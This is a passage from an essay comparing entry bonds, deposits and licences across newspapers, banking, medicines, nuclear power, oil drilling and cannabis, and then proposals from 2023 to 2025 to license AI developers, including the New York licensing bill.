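Enforcement was erratic. The *East London Observer*, a local paper with no politics, had appeared for ten years without a bond before the Board sued it for £240. The *Hornsey Hornet* received a warning for switching from monthly to fortnightly publication. The *Saturday Review* had to give security even though, on Milner Gibson's reading, it was too large and expensive for the law to cover.

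The bond also undermined a rule that almost everyone accepted, that publishers should register their names and addresses. Milner Gibson wanted them to register so that people they libelled could find them. The owner of the *East London Observer* did not object to this, but he would not ask somebody else to answer for his conduct, so he neither provided guarantors nor registered. Because Parliament required guarantors as well as registration, it lost some of the information that registration alone would have supplied.

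Acton Smee Ayrton, who had introduced two repeal bills, pointed out that the bonds also increased the risk for suppliers who gave publishers paper or equipment on credit. If a publisher forfeited his bond, the Crown's claim came ahead of everyone else's.

The best defence of the bond came from Montagu Chambers in a debate of June 1868, reported in Hansard. When a paper attacked the state or a private person, he said, it was often hard to trace the owners and harder still to make them pay, so the law should ensure that there was "a solvent party to proceed against". He thought size and price a reasonable guide, since the owner of a substantial paper could probably pay. Another member asked whether blasphemy became respectable when it cost sixpence instead of threepence.

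The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then an MP, compared the bond to making every physician give security that he would not poison his patients. He said it was surely enough to punish the ones who did. Mill's comparison is strongest for crimes that prison can deter. But Chambers was worried about fines and damages that nobody could collect, and punishing an offender who has no money does not compensate the person he harmed.

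By then Charles Bradlaugh, the bond's most determined opponent, was already in court. He ran the *National Reformer*, an atheist and republican weekly that cost twopence. In the spring of 1868 the Board demanded sureties of £400. According to his daughter's biography of him, available from Project Gutenberg, he refused and printed "Published in Defiance of Her Majesty's Government" in the paper.

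The Crown claimed £50 for each day of publication and £20 for each copy, which was 2,400 times the cover price. The biography estimates that the penalties on two issues alone came to about a quarter of a million pounds. The first trial collapsed in June because only ten jurors appeared and neither side asked the court to find more. The Liberal government that took office in December revived the case and won a verdict in February 1869, though Bradlaugh still had seven points of law to argue.

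The Attorney General told the court he would not enforce the penalties if Bradlaugh gave the bond. But a guarantor would have had to promise to pay if a jury found blasphemy in a paper that existed to criticise religion, and Bradlaugh's daughter thought only an insane friend would have agreed. The bond was a nuisance for most publishers, but it came close to a ban for the *National Reformer* because a conviction was so likely.

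Parliament repealed the law in 1869, after two earlier bills from Ayrton had passed the Commons and failed in the Lords. In April, when he was in charge of a third bill, Ayrton told MPs that Parliament had passed these laws in troubled times that were now over. According to Hansard, the committee's discussion was short, and the only reservation came from a member who wanted to be sure that the British Museum would continue to preserve newspapers. The repeal became law on 12 July, according to UK Parliament's *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms*. C82's *Laws relating to printers* lists the Act of 1819 among those repealed in full.

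### Caution money in France

The French deposit began with a law of 9 June 1819, part of a liberal reform that replaced censorship with trial by jury. The owner of a political paper had to deposit government stock but kept the income from it. If a court ruled against the paper, the deposit covered the costs of the case first, then damages, then fines, so anyone the paper had libelled was paid before the treasury. The owner had fifteen days to pay what he owed and restore the deposit to its full amount. If he missed the deadline, the paper had to stop publishing until he did.

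Defenders of the deposit argued that it gave victims of libel something to collect and put newspapers in the hands of people with a stake in public order, who would hesitate to call for a riot. Supporters of the British bond had given much the same reasons.

The size of the deposit changed with the politics of the time. A law of July 1828 lowered it, and the government that came to power in the revolution of 1830 lowered it again. In September 1835, after an attempt on the King's life, the same government raised it steeply and required it in cash. The revolution of February 1848 ended the deposit for a few months, and hundreds of new papers appeared. In June the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris, and the authorities began restoring the deposit.

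The priest and democrat Félicité de Lamennais closed his paper, *Le Peuple constituant*, in July 1848 rather than raise the caution money. In the last issue he complained that a man now needed gold, a great deal of gold, to enjoy the right to speak, and he ended with the words "Silence to the poor!" Lamb had made the same objection in London 29 years earlier.

A law of 9 August 1848 brought the deposit back, and another of 16 July 1850 replaced it. The text of the second, in the official Bulletin des lois, required owners to pay cash into the treasury, which paid them interest. The amount depended on where and how often a paper came out:

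| Place of publication | More frequent papers | Less frequent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Paris region and the Rhône (which includes Lyon) | 24,000 francs (more than three issues a week) | 18,000 francs |
| Other towns of 50,000 people or more | 6,000 francs (more than five issues a week) | 3,000 francs |
| Elsewhere | 3,600 francs (more than five issues a week) | 1,800 francs |

The 24,000-franc deposit equalled twenty years' wages for a worker who earned 4 francs a day for 300 days a year. At roughly 25 francs to the pound, it was about £960, more than twice the London bond, and the French owner had to hand over the money up front.

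The yearly cost was much smaller than the deposit. If an owner borrowed the 24,000 francs at 6 per cent and the treasury paid him 3 per cent, his net cost was 720 francs a year. A publisher with good credit could treat this as a business expense, but the treasury's interest did not help someone who could not get a loan.

The law of 1850 also required a newspaper's manager to pay the full penalty within three days of a conviction for a press offence. If he appealed to the highest court, he still had to lodge the money. He then had to take the receipt to the public prosecutor by the fourth day. Without the receipt, the paper had to stop publishing, and if it continued, it faced the penalties for publishing without a deposit.

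Papers outside the Paris region and the Rhône could owe money before any verdict. For example, if a provincial manager was already awaiting trial when the authorities sent him for trial on a second charge with a maximum fine of 4,000 francs, he had three days to lodge half of that, 2,000 francs, even if he was challenging the decision. These extra deposits could not total more than the paper's original deposit, but a run of accusations could still double the money a paper had tied up, or close the paper, without a jury convicting anyone.

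The most important exemption from the deposit was for non-political papers. *Le Petit Journal*, founded in 1863, avoided both the deposit and the stamp duty by leaving out politics, and built a mass readership on crime stories and serial fiction. As a result, poor readers had plenty to read, but less of it was about how France was governed.

The scale also set lower deposits for papers that came out less often. A political paper in a large provincial town could halve its deposit by dropping from six issues a week to five. Legislators anticipated one way of evading the rules, so they counted irregular instalments in the same way as issues on fixed days. They also exempted foreign-language papers printed in France for distribution abroad, which served the printing trade and posed little danger to the government.

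After seizing power in December 1851, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte raised the deposit again by a decree of February 1852. He also required political papers to get the government's permission, and let officials warn and then suspend them. The deposit became a smaller obstacle than the permission requirement, since a publisher who could afford the deposit might still be refused. Parliament dropped the permission requirement in 1868 but kept the deposit. A new republican government abolished the deposit in 1870, and a conservative assembly restored it the next year.

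France's press law of 29 July 1881 finally abolished caution money. Anyone could now start a newspaper without permission or a deposit. Publishers still had to file a declaration beforehand giving the title and naming the manager and the printer, and courts could still punish defamation and other press offences.

### Later securities in India and Singapore

British officials revived newspaper deposits in India after Parliament had given them up at home. Under the Indian Press Act of 1910, magistrates could demand deposits from people who opened printing presses or published newspapers. The provincial government could declare a deposit forfeit without a conviction if it decided that the paper had printed prohibited matter, though the publisher could challenge the forfeiture in the High Court. To carry on, he had to deposit a larger sum, and after a further offence the government could confiscate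 the press itself. The legislature repealed the Act in 1922, but the government obtained similar powers in 1931, during the civil disobedience campaign against British rule.

In Britain and France, no one could take the money permanently until a court had convicted the publisher or awarded damages against him. In India, the authority that objected to an article could itself make the publisher forfeit the money. This gave newspapers reason to avoid offending officials, regardless of how a court might have judged the article.

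Singapore applied the idea to the internet in June 2013. It required individual licences for news sites that reported regularly on the country and had a large local readership. Each site had to post a bond of S$50,000 and take down prohibited material within 24 hours of an official order. The regulator first named ten sites, nine owned by the country's two big media companies and one by Yahoo, so the bond was a small expense for all of them. Operators of independent sites worried more, because they could have to post the same bond if they attracted enough readers.

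## Licences and financial security in banking, medicines, nuclear power and oil

Few people have measured the effects of the newspaper bonds. Economists have better evidence from other trades, where official records cover every firm. Free banks in the American states had to make a deposit but did not need a licence that an official could refuse. Drug makers need approval for each product but make no deposit. Nuclear operators need licences and also share the cost of each other's accidents. Texas oil drillers already had licences when the state began requiring bonds, so their case shows most clearly what a bond adds to a licence.

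### How deposits replaced bank charters

Before 1838, anyone who wanted to open a bank in New York needed a charter, a special act of the state legislature. Supporters thought this system kept out fraud, because "men of straw" would not dare to appear before legislators. But from 1821 the state constitution required a two-thirds majority in both houses for each charter, and the legislature chartered only twelve new banks between then and 1828, according to *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn, 2006).

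Bank charters were valuable because they were scarce. In 1812 the governor suspended the legislature for sixty days and accused five members of taking bribes from promoters of a new bank. Both houses approved the bank's charter soon after they returned. By the 1830s the governing Democrats were giving shares in new banks to their supporters so openly that the state's bank commissioners, who were Democrats themselves, objected. Voters turned the Democrats out in 1837, and the new legislature passed the free banking law the next year.

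Under that law, an entrepreneur with the minimum capital no longer had to persuade anyone that a town needed a bank or that he was fit to run it. He bought government bonds, or mortgages on property, and lodged them with the state comptroller. In return, the comptroller gave him banknotes, which he could lend to customers and which circulated as money. He kept the interest on the bonds as long as he exchanged his notes for gold or silver coin whenever a holder asked. If he refused even one holder and did not resume payment within ten days, the comptroller sold the bonds and shared the proceeds among the noteholders. The bank's depositors had no such protection.

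By 1860 eighteen states had passed similar laws. The historian Bray Hammond joked that becoming a banker in New York had become only slightly harder than becoming a bricklayer.

The deposit was larger than the newspaper bonds, and it grew with the business. A banker had to lodge more bonds for every note he issued, whereas a publisher gave the same security however many copies he sold. But a banker could build up a large deposit with only a small stake of his own, because he could spend his new notes on more bonds, lodge those with the state, and receive still more notes.

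*Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (Bodenhorn, 2004) separated the effect of dropping the charter from the effect of requiring the deposit by comparing counties in New York with counties in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania during the booms of the 1830s and 1850s. Massachusetts had long granted charters freely and Pennsylvania had not, and neither made much use of free banking in those years. New York gained many more new banks, as expected once the legislature stopped refusing applicants, but the total capital invested in banking did not grow significantly faster. Bodenhorn argues that the bonds banks had to deposit paid a low return, which made banking less profitable, so investors put less into it.

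### Why free banks failed

Free banking had a terrible reputation. In the traditional account, swindlers set up "wildcat" banks in places so remote that only wildcats lived there, circulated their banknotes in distant towns, and disappeared. Examiners supposedly found kegs of nails with a layer of coins on top.

Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, checked this account against state auditors' reports for 709 free banks in New York, Wisconsin, Indiana and Minnesota. Of these, 339 closed before the end of 1863. But many banks closed without costing noteholders anything. Rolnick and Weber counted a bank as failed only if it paid less than face value for its notes, and found 104 failures among the 678 banks for which they had the information. The rate varied widely:

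| State | Free banks | Failed (share of banks with known outcome) | Loss per dollar of failed banks' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 34 (8%) | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 37 (26%) | 24 cents |
| Indiana | 104 | 24 (31%) | 11 to 15 cents |
| Minnesota | 16 | 9 (56%) | 71 cents |

They estimated noteholders' total losses in the four states at about $1.6 million, whereas earlier writers had described losses of millions in single states. Most of the banks were not fly-by-night operations. Outside Minnesota, they lasted 6.3 years on average, and only 14 per cent lasted less than a year.

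Although the bonds were supposed to cover every note, noteholders could lose money where a state valued bonds at face value instead of market price, because this could make fraud profitable. If a bond with a face value of $100 sold for $80, a banker could buy it, receive $100 in notes, spend them and leave town with a gain of $20. The noteholders would then share the $80 from the sale of the bond. The economist Hugh Rockoff argued that wildcat banking flourished in states with this rule.

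Rolnick and Weber (1982), in *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, blamed falling bond prices instead, and showed that most failures came when those prices were falling. A note was payable on demand, but the bonds behind it would not mature for years, and their price could drop in the meantime. If a bank had issued $100,000 in notes against $100,000 in bonds and the bonds fell by a quarter, noteholders who suspected trouble would hurry to exchange their notes for coin. The owners could put in more of their own money or let the bank fail, in which case the state had to sell the bonds at the low price.

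Their final test, published in 1984, covered the 96 of the 104 failures that they could date. Of these, 76 came during major falls in asset prices, and only 11 fitted the wildcat account alone.

Rolnick and Weber had left out Illinois, which was a harder test because it had a worse reputation than most states. Economopoulos (1988), in *Illinois Free Banking Experience*, found that 91 of 140 free banks there failed, all during falls in bond prices and only two before 1861. Southern state debt made up 68 per cent of the banks' bond holdings, and the price of Tennessee bonds fell by 55 per cent between June 1860 and June 1861, as the country moved into civil war.

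Few of the Illinois banks appear to have been frauds. Economopoulos checked each failed bank for a short life, a remote location, and bond purchases made when fraud would have been profitable. Only one bank showed all three signs, and about half of the failed banks for which he had locations were in towns of more than 1,000 people. But he found that noteholders lost $3.5 million in Illinois, more than in the other four states combined. Those holding notes from the banks that failed in 1861 lost about a third of their money.

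The state may have made matters worse by trying to protect the deposit. When a bank's deposited bonds fell below the value of its notes, Illinois had to ask it for more security. In November 1860 the commissioners demanded this from 22 banks, and the next year from nearly all of them. Economopoulos could not tell whether the demands or the noteholders finally caused the banks to fail. The French newspaper laws had a similar weakness, since they required a publisher to refill his deposit just after he paid damages or a fine.

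According to later research, the bankers were partly responsible for the failures. Jaremski (2010), in *Free Bank Failures*, used annual balance sheets to estimate what raised a bank's chance of failing each year. Almost 30 per cent of the 872 free banks in his data failed. He concluded that tying notes to bonds was the underlying problem, but that a bank could have survived by making more loans and issuing fewer notes. *Bank failures in banking panics* reports that the banks with the riskiest bonds and the most debt beforehand were more likely to fail and cost their noteholders more.

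These failures happened mainly because of what the states accepted as security. New York mostly accepted its own bonds and those of the federal government, and its banks' notes were worth at least 99 cents on the dollar throughout. Illinois accepted bonds from states that were about to go to war with the Union. A cash deposit would have kept its value but left the banks nothing to lend. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether a licensing board would have done better, because legislatures had granted charters for political loyalty and money as well as competence.

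### Approval of new medicines

American drug companies need permission for each new product. Congress introduced this requirement after a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent in 1937 and killed about a hundred people, many of them children. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

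In 1962, Congress changed this procedure so that a company had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, however long that took, and had to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The amendments also gave the FDA power over trials, so a company needed clearance before testing a new drug on people.

The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass the amendments. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. Each request restarted the 60 days. She was still reviewing the application when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

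The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, points out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide, although people often say it did. The institute adds that the FDA might well have approved the drug in the end, and cites two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it out. Ordinary laboratory rats and mice show little sign of the harm, so the usual animal tests could have missed it. If so, Kelsey's delay protected Americans by allowing time for evidence to arrive from countries that had approved the drug sooner.

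The requirement to prove effectiveness also had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The new control over trials was more relevant, because Merrell had given American doctors about 2.5 million tablets to try on patients while it waited for approval, with little record of who took them. At least seventeen children harmed by the drug were born in the United States.

### What drug approval cost

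*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) contains the best-known estimate of the cost of the 1962 amendments. According to Peltzman's figures, as reproduced in Stanford University course notes, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. (A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient nobody has sold before.) New combinations and copies of existing ingredients fell even further, from 298 a year to 94.

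A fall in the number of new drugs could be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. An approval authority can err by letting a bad drug through or by keeping a good one out, and Peltzman tried to estimate the monetary cost of both errors. He estimated how much people had wasted on ineffective drugs before 1962 and how much of that waste the amendments prevented. He then compared this saving with the benefits people lost because effective drugs never reached the market. He estimated that the loss was much larger than the saving, and that on balance the amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their spending on drugs.

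Development also became slower and more expensive. A history published by the Cato Institute puts the cost of a new drug at about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the figure in the early 1960s. Smaller American firms in particular stopped developing new drugs.

Critics disputed both halves of Peltzman's calculation. The annual number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted, but the averages for 1951 to 1962 don't show this. The FDA argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries, that important advances were arriving about as often as before, and that most of the missing drugs would have added little.

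If science alone were responsible, the decline should have been similar in every country. In 1978, the economist Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found that American and British drug companies were both getting fewer new drugs for their research money, but that the decline had been about twice as steep in the United States. This suggests that the amendments caused part, but not all, of the American decline.

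For the second half of the calculation, Peltzman inferred how well drugs worked largely from expert ratings and what doctors kept prescribing. From 1966, the government assessed this more directly by asking National Academy of Sciences panels to review the drugs that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962. The FDA eventually classed 1,051 of the 3,443 products as ineffective. That is far more waste than Peltzman had allowed for, although a product that failed the new standard of proof may still have helped some people.

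An essay on the Cato Institute's website reviewed studies of whether the FDA was too strict and found no obvious way to settle the question, because the answer depends on how one values different risks. It described the policy world's response to these studies as "exceedingly chilly".

More recent evidence about entry is cleaner, but it concerns generic drugs, which are cheap copies of existing ones. In 2017 Congress renewed and revised the fees and procedures for approving them. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that many more manufacturers then entered the market and that prices fell. Easier copying also reduces the reward for inventing new drugs, but in the paper's model the gains to consumers outweighed that loss.

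### Why experienced applicants wait less

Large, established drug companies have tended to get approval faster than newcomers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that an honest regulator could produce this pattern, even though it looks like regulatory capture.

In his model, the agency is unsure how safe each drug is and can learn more by waiting. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the agency's reputation and be hard to undo. Suppose two companies submit equally good data, but one has already had ten drugs approved without trouble. The agency has seen how that company runs its trials and reports bad results, so it needs less reassurance. The newcomer therefore waits longer, even though nobody at the agency wants to protect its rival.

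Carpenter and colleagues also found that the first company with a drug for a given disease has an advantage. Patients with no treatment press the agency to hurry, but that pressure eases once they have one, so later applicants wait longer.

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the wait for drug approval by letting the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed this finding, citing its own data. If the finding is right, reviewers approved some drugs they would have questioned further with more time.

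All of these results concern prior approval, and drug companies pay no deposit to get it. The results are the closest evidence on proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA.

### Nuclear licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors in the United States, but only under a federal licence. For decades a company had to apply for a construction permit with a preliminary design, and then for an operating licence when the plant was nearly finished. Opponents could demand hearings at both stages.

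Because regulators decided separately whether a nuclear plant could be built and whether it could operate, a utility could spend billions of dollars before knowing if it could run the plant. A utility on Long Island began building the Shoreham plant in 1973 and spent well over $5 billion on it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators required evacuation plans for the area around a reactor, and the local and state governments refused to take part in one. By the time the company received a full operating licence in 1989, it had already agreed to close the plant, which never sold power commercially.

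That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, introduced a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first built under one. The review took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012. Construction then took eleven to twelve years, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Most of the delay came after approval, though the company still had to satisfy inspectors that it was building exactly what the licence described. So few companies have built reactors in the United States since the 1980s that it is hard to separate the licence's effect on cost from the effects of poor management and lost skills.

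### Pooled cover under the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, insurers would not cover more than $60 million for a reactor accident, and companies refused to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy that $60 million of insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

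Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the operators. A power company with a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, a figure that dates from January 2024. It must also promise to contribute to the pool if an accident at any American reactor costs more than the insurance pays. Under the 2023 adjustment, it could owe about $158 million per reactor for each accident, with payments capped at about $25 million a year. Some 95 reactors take part, so the pool could raise about $15 billion. Congress has extended the arrangement to the end of 2065.

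If a nuclear accident caused $2 billion in harm, the damaged plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million. The operators of all 95 reactors would split the remaining $1.5 billion, paying about $16 million per reactor whether or not they were at fault.

An entry deposit ensures that a company has at least a certain amount to lose, whereas a liability cap limits how much it can lose. A company hands over the deposit before it starts, but nuclear operators pay into their pool only after an accident, so victims depend on the other operators still being able to pay. The commission reduces that risk by requiring each operator to show that it could raise a year's contribution.

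The pool also gives operators a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant and grade it in private. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how chief executives used these grades to put pressure on weak performers. They did so partly because of the shared payments, but also because a second serious accident would have turned the public and regulators against all of them. Besides its share of the pool, an operator stands to lose its reactor, which can be worth billions of dollars.

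Nobody has ever had to pay into the pool. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the cover for a single site. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because the public would bear the cost of any harm above it. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued this subsidy at only about $600,000 a year for each reactor, but the figure depends on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and none has ever happened in the United States.

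In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability, but the law required it to hold only 120 billion yen of security for the site. Compensation for the 2011 accident has passed 10 trillion yen, several times what the American system could raise. The company could not have paid this alone, so the government lent it the money to stay in business. The company's unlimited liability meant little once the harm exceeded its assets, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem.

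### The Texas drilling bond

Oil companies leave behind wells that may leak into groundwater unless someone seals them with cement. A small company can pump a well until it is no longer profitable and then go bankrupt. The state must then seal the well or leave it unsealed.

Texas drillers needed a licence from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, which they renewed every year. Many could avoid posting security by paying a small fee. In 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring nearly all drillers to post security. Under the standard scale, a company with up to ten wells had to post $25,000, one with 11 to 99 wells $50,000, and one with 100 or more $250,000. Most bought a surety bond instead of handing over cash. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set the price based on a company's ability to pay for damage and its safety record, so careless drillers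 paid more.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's records to measure what happened after the requirement was introduced. Each company became subject to it when its licence came up for renewal, so he could compare companies that had just become subject to it with others that had not. A change in the oil price is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

Small companies were affected most. According to a 2014 working version of the paper, about 6 per cent of producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mainly small, and they were more likely than the rest to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80 per cent of companies, those that stayed in business cut their oil production by about 4 per cent on average.

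Boomhower found that larger companies with better records took over most of the lost output. Some expensive production stopped, but he thought it might have been doing more harm than good, since its owners had never expected to pay for the damage. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially, including on groundwater contamination.

The licence did not change, so these results reflect the financial security requirement. They fit Shavell's theory closely. The companies with the least to lose had been taking the most risk, and requiring them to put something at stake either made them more careful or drove them out. Because Texas used surety bonds, some of the effect may have come from insurers refusing risky companies or charging them more, which would not have happened with cash deposits.

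Although the bonds have changed how small companies behave, they are far too small to pay for cleanup. A company with exactly 100 wells posts $2,500 for each, and one with 1,000 wells posts $250 for each, while sealing a single well commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars. After 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, a campaigner warned in the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* that taxpayers would end up paying. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, which took over ageing wells in New Mexico in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left 401 wells behind, many of them idle.

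### Licensed and unlicensed cannabis in California

Texas drillers could not easily carry on in secret, because an oil well is hard to hide and its output goes through pipelines and refineries that keep records. Cannabis growers can avoid detection more easily. California voters legalised recreational cannabis in 2016, and licensed shops opened in January 2018. The state already had a large illegal industry, and legislators hoped licences would bring it into the open.

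Licensed cannabis growers in California bear costs that unlicensed growers avoid. They need permission from both the state and the local government, and often an environmental review. More than half of the state's cities and counties do not allow cannabis shops. Licensed sellers collect state and local taxes, and every batch must pass laboratory tests for pesticides, mould and other contaminants. Valdes-Donoso, Sumner and Goldstein estimated in 2020 that testing alone added about $136 to the cost of a pound of cannabis, roughly 10 per cent of the legal wholesale price. Much of this was the value of batches that failed and had to be destroyed.

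According to an estimate commissioned by California's cannabis regulator, licensed growers produced about 1.4 million pounds of cannabis in 2024 and unlicensed growers about 11.4 million. Less than half of the cannabis that Californians themselves consumed that year came from licensed sources, six years after licensed shops opened.

The estimate of illegal output is uncertain because it is based on seizures, surveys and assumptions about yields. Cheaper licences could also achieve less than the estimate implies. Californians consume under 4 million pounds a year, so most of the unlicensed crop goes to other states, where no California licence allows a grower to sell. Within California, taxes, testing and local bans all make illegal sellers more attractive, and the figures do not show how much each contributes.

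California also requires each licence holder to have a $5,000 bond to cover the cost of destroying cannabis if the state orders it. A grower can buy the bond for a small yearly premium, so the requirement can explain very little of the illegal market.

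## Proposals to license AI developers, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the head of a leading AI company asked Congress to license the industry. Banks, drug companies and reactor operators had already needed licences for decades. By the end of 2025, American politicians, researchers and campaigners had drafted several schemes for licensing AI developers, but none had become law, and state lawmakers mostly preferred to make developers publish their safety plans.

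### The Senate testimony and the 2023 framework

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When a senator asked what rules he would write, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts. He said the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. IBM's witness disagreed about the agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

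That September Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the hearing, and the Republican Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law. Companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by AI could sue.

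Congress did not turn the framework into law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but they did not need its permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would stop developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Congress had not passed it by the end of the year.

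By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 authors published two months after Altman's testimony, set out the reasoning behind a licence in more detail. It argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and because those abilities can spread quickly to others.

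*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed that governments first help develop safety standards. A developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. Developers would also have to register and report, so that regulators knew who was building what. Finally, the paper argued that governments needed a way to make developers comply, since voluntary certification would help but probably not be enough. A government could give an authority power to make the standards binding and punish breaches, or it could license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development.

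A licence was therefore one possible method of enforcement, and it depended on the other two parts. An official cannot judge an application without a standard, or find an unlicensed developer without information about who is training models. A contributor to the paper, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, put gathering this information first among the steps governments could take at once.

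*Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, academia and research institutes. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant defended this broad coalition but conceded that papers with many authors often make weaker recommendations. The participant also warned that loud calls for regulation from industry could backfire, because people might suspect ulterior motives.

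### Which stage to license

A licence can cover a model's hardware, training or deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to release it to customers.

One advantage of licensing hardware is that large data centres are few and hard to hide. Officials could require protection against theft before anyone trained a model in one. But a hardware licence gives officials little information about what a model can do, and it does not cover work done elsewhere. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that people could already train modestly sophisticated models on networks of scattered machines.

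A training licence lets the authority set security conditions for the developer and require tests during training. But the authority must decide on the licence before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) pointed out that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training, although that is when dangerous ones are likely to arise.

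A deployment licence lets officials examine a finished model and require the developer to monitor how people use it. But it comes too late to prevent theft, and it may miss a model that the developer never releases, such as a powerful one that a company could use internally to trade on financial markets.

These licences can be combined. Smith suggested that an authority could license only deployment but make approval depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. This would give developers a reason to take care during training without making them apply twice.

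### New York's licensing bill

New York State's Bill A3356 of 2025, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, was one of the most detailed attempts to write AI licensing into law. It covered far more than frontier models, since its list of "high-risk" systems included software that significantly influenced health care, scored people's credit, profiled them for advertising or helped a government agency make decisions. It had no compute threshold, so a small firm whose software sorted patient records could have needed the same licence as OpenAI.

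The bill created three kinds of permission, all issued by the state government:

| Permission | Who would need it |
|---|---|
| Licence | Anyone operating a high-risk system in the state (for autonomous weapons, anyone developing one) |
| Supplemental licence | A company that already had a licence, for each further high-risk system it developed |
| Certificate of compliance | The owner of another system that connected to a licensed one, after a cybersecurity check |

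A firm would have needed a full licence if it connected to a licensed system to give its own product high-risk abilities. This requirement could have applied to many companies that build products on other companies' models.

For most systems, the bill required a licence to deploy but not to train. The secretary of state could refuse an applicant whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the community's confidence. This test resembles the character check for lawyers and provides no criteria for judging whether a model is safe.

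Once licensed, an operator would have needed the secretary's written consent before making changes that gave its system new functions or altered how it made decisions. If the secretary did not answer within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the operator could go ahead. This was an improvement on the English Act of 1662, which set no deadline for the licenser. But reviewing a complete rewrite could take 180 business days, and the secretary could add 180 days to that, for a total of about 14 months. It was also unclear whether retraining a model would need consent, because the rules referred to changes in source code, while a model's behaviour depends largely on its weights.

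The bill let officials set the fees, taking into account the size of the business, the risk and the cost of enforcement. Together the fees had to pay for the whole scheme. A rejected applicant would get back the licence fee but not the investigation fee.

Other requirements might have cost operators more. Each operator would have had to appoint an ethics board of at least five outsiders to report every year on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely. Nobody could complete such a list for a general-purpose model. The system would also have had to log every run, and the operator would have had to keep the logs for ten years.

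Under the bill, breaking the rules could bring a civil penalty of up to the amount gained or the damage caused, whichever was greater. It would also be a felony to deliberately let a high-risk system's source code spread beyond control without written permission, and a misdemeanour to do so through negligence. Someone who published an open-source system could therefore face prosecution. If someone else's platform hosted the code publicly, that platform would count as the operator and need the licence.

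New York's bill required no bond, deposit or insurance, so the judgment-proof problem would remain.

The bill has not become law. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a different measure, the RAISE Act, which focuses on large frontier developers and does not require them to have a licence.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

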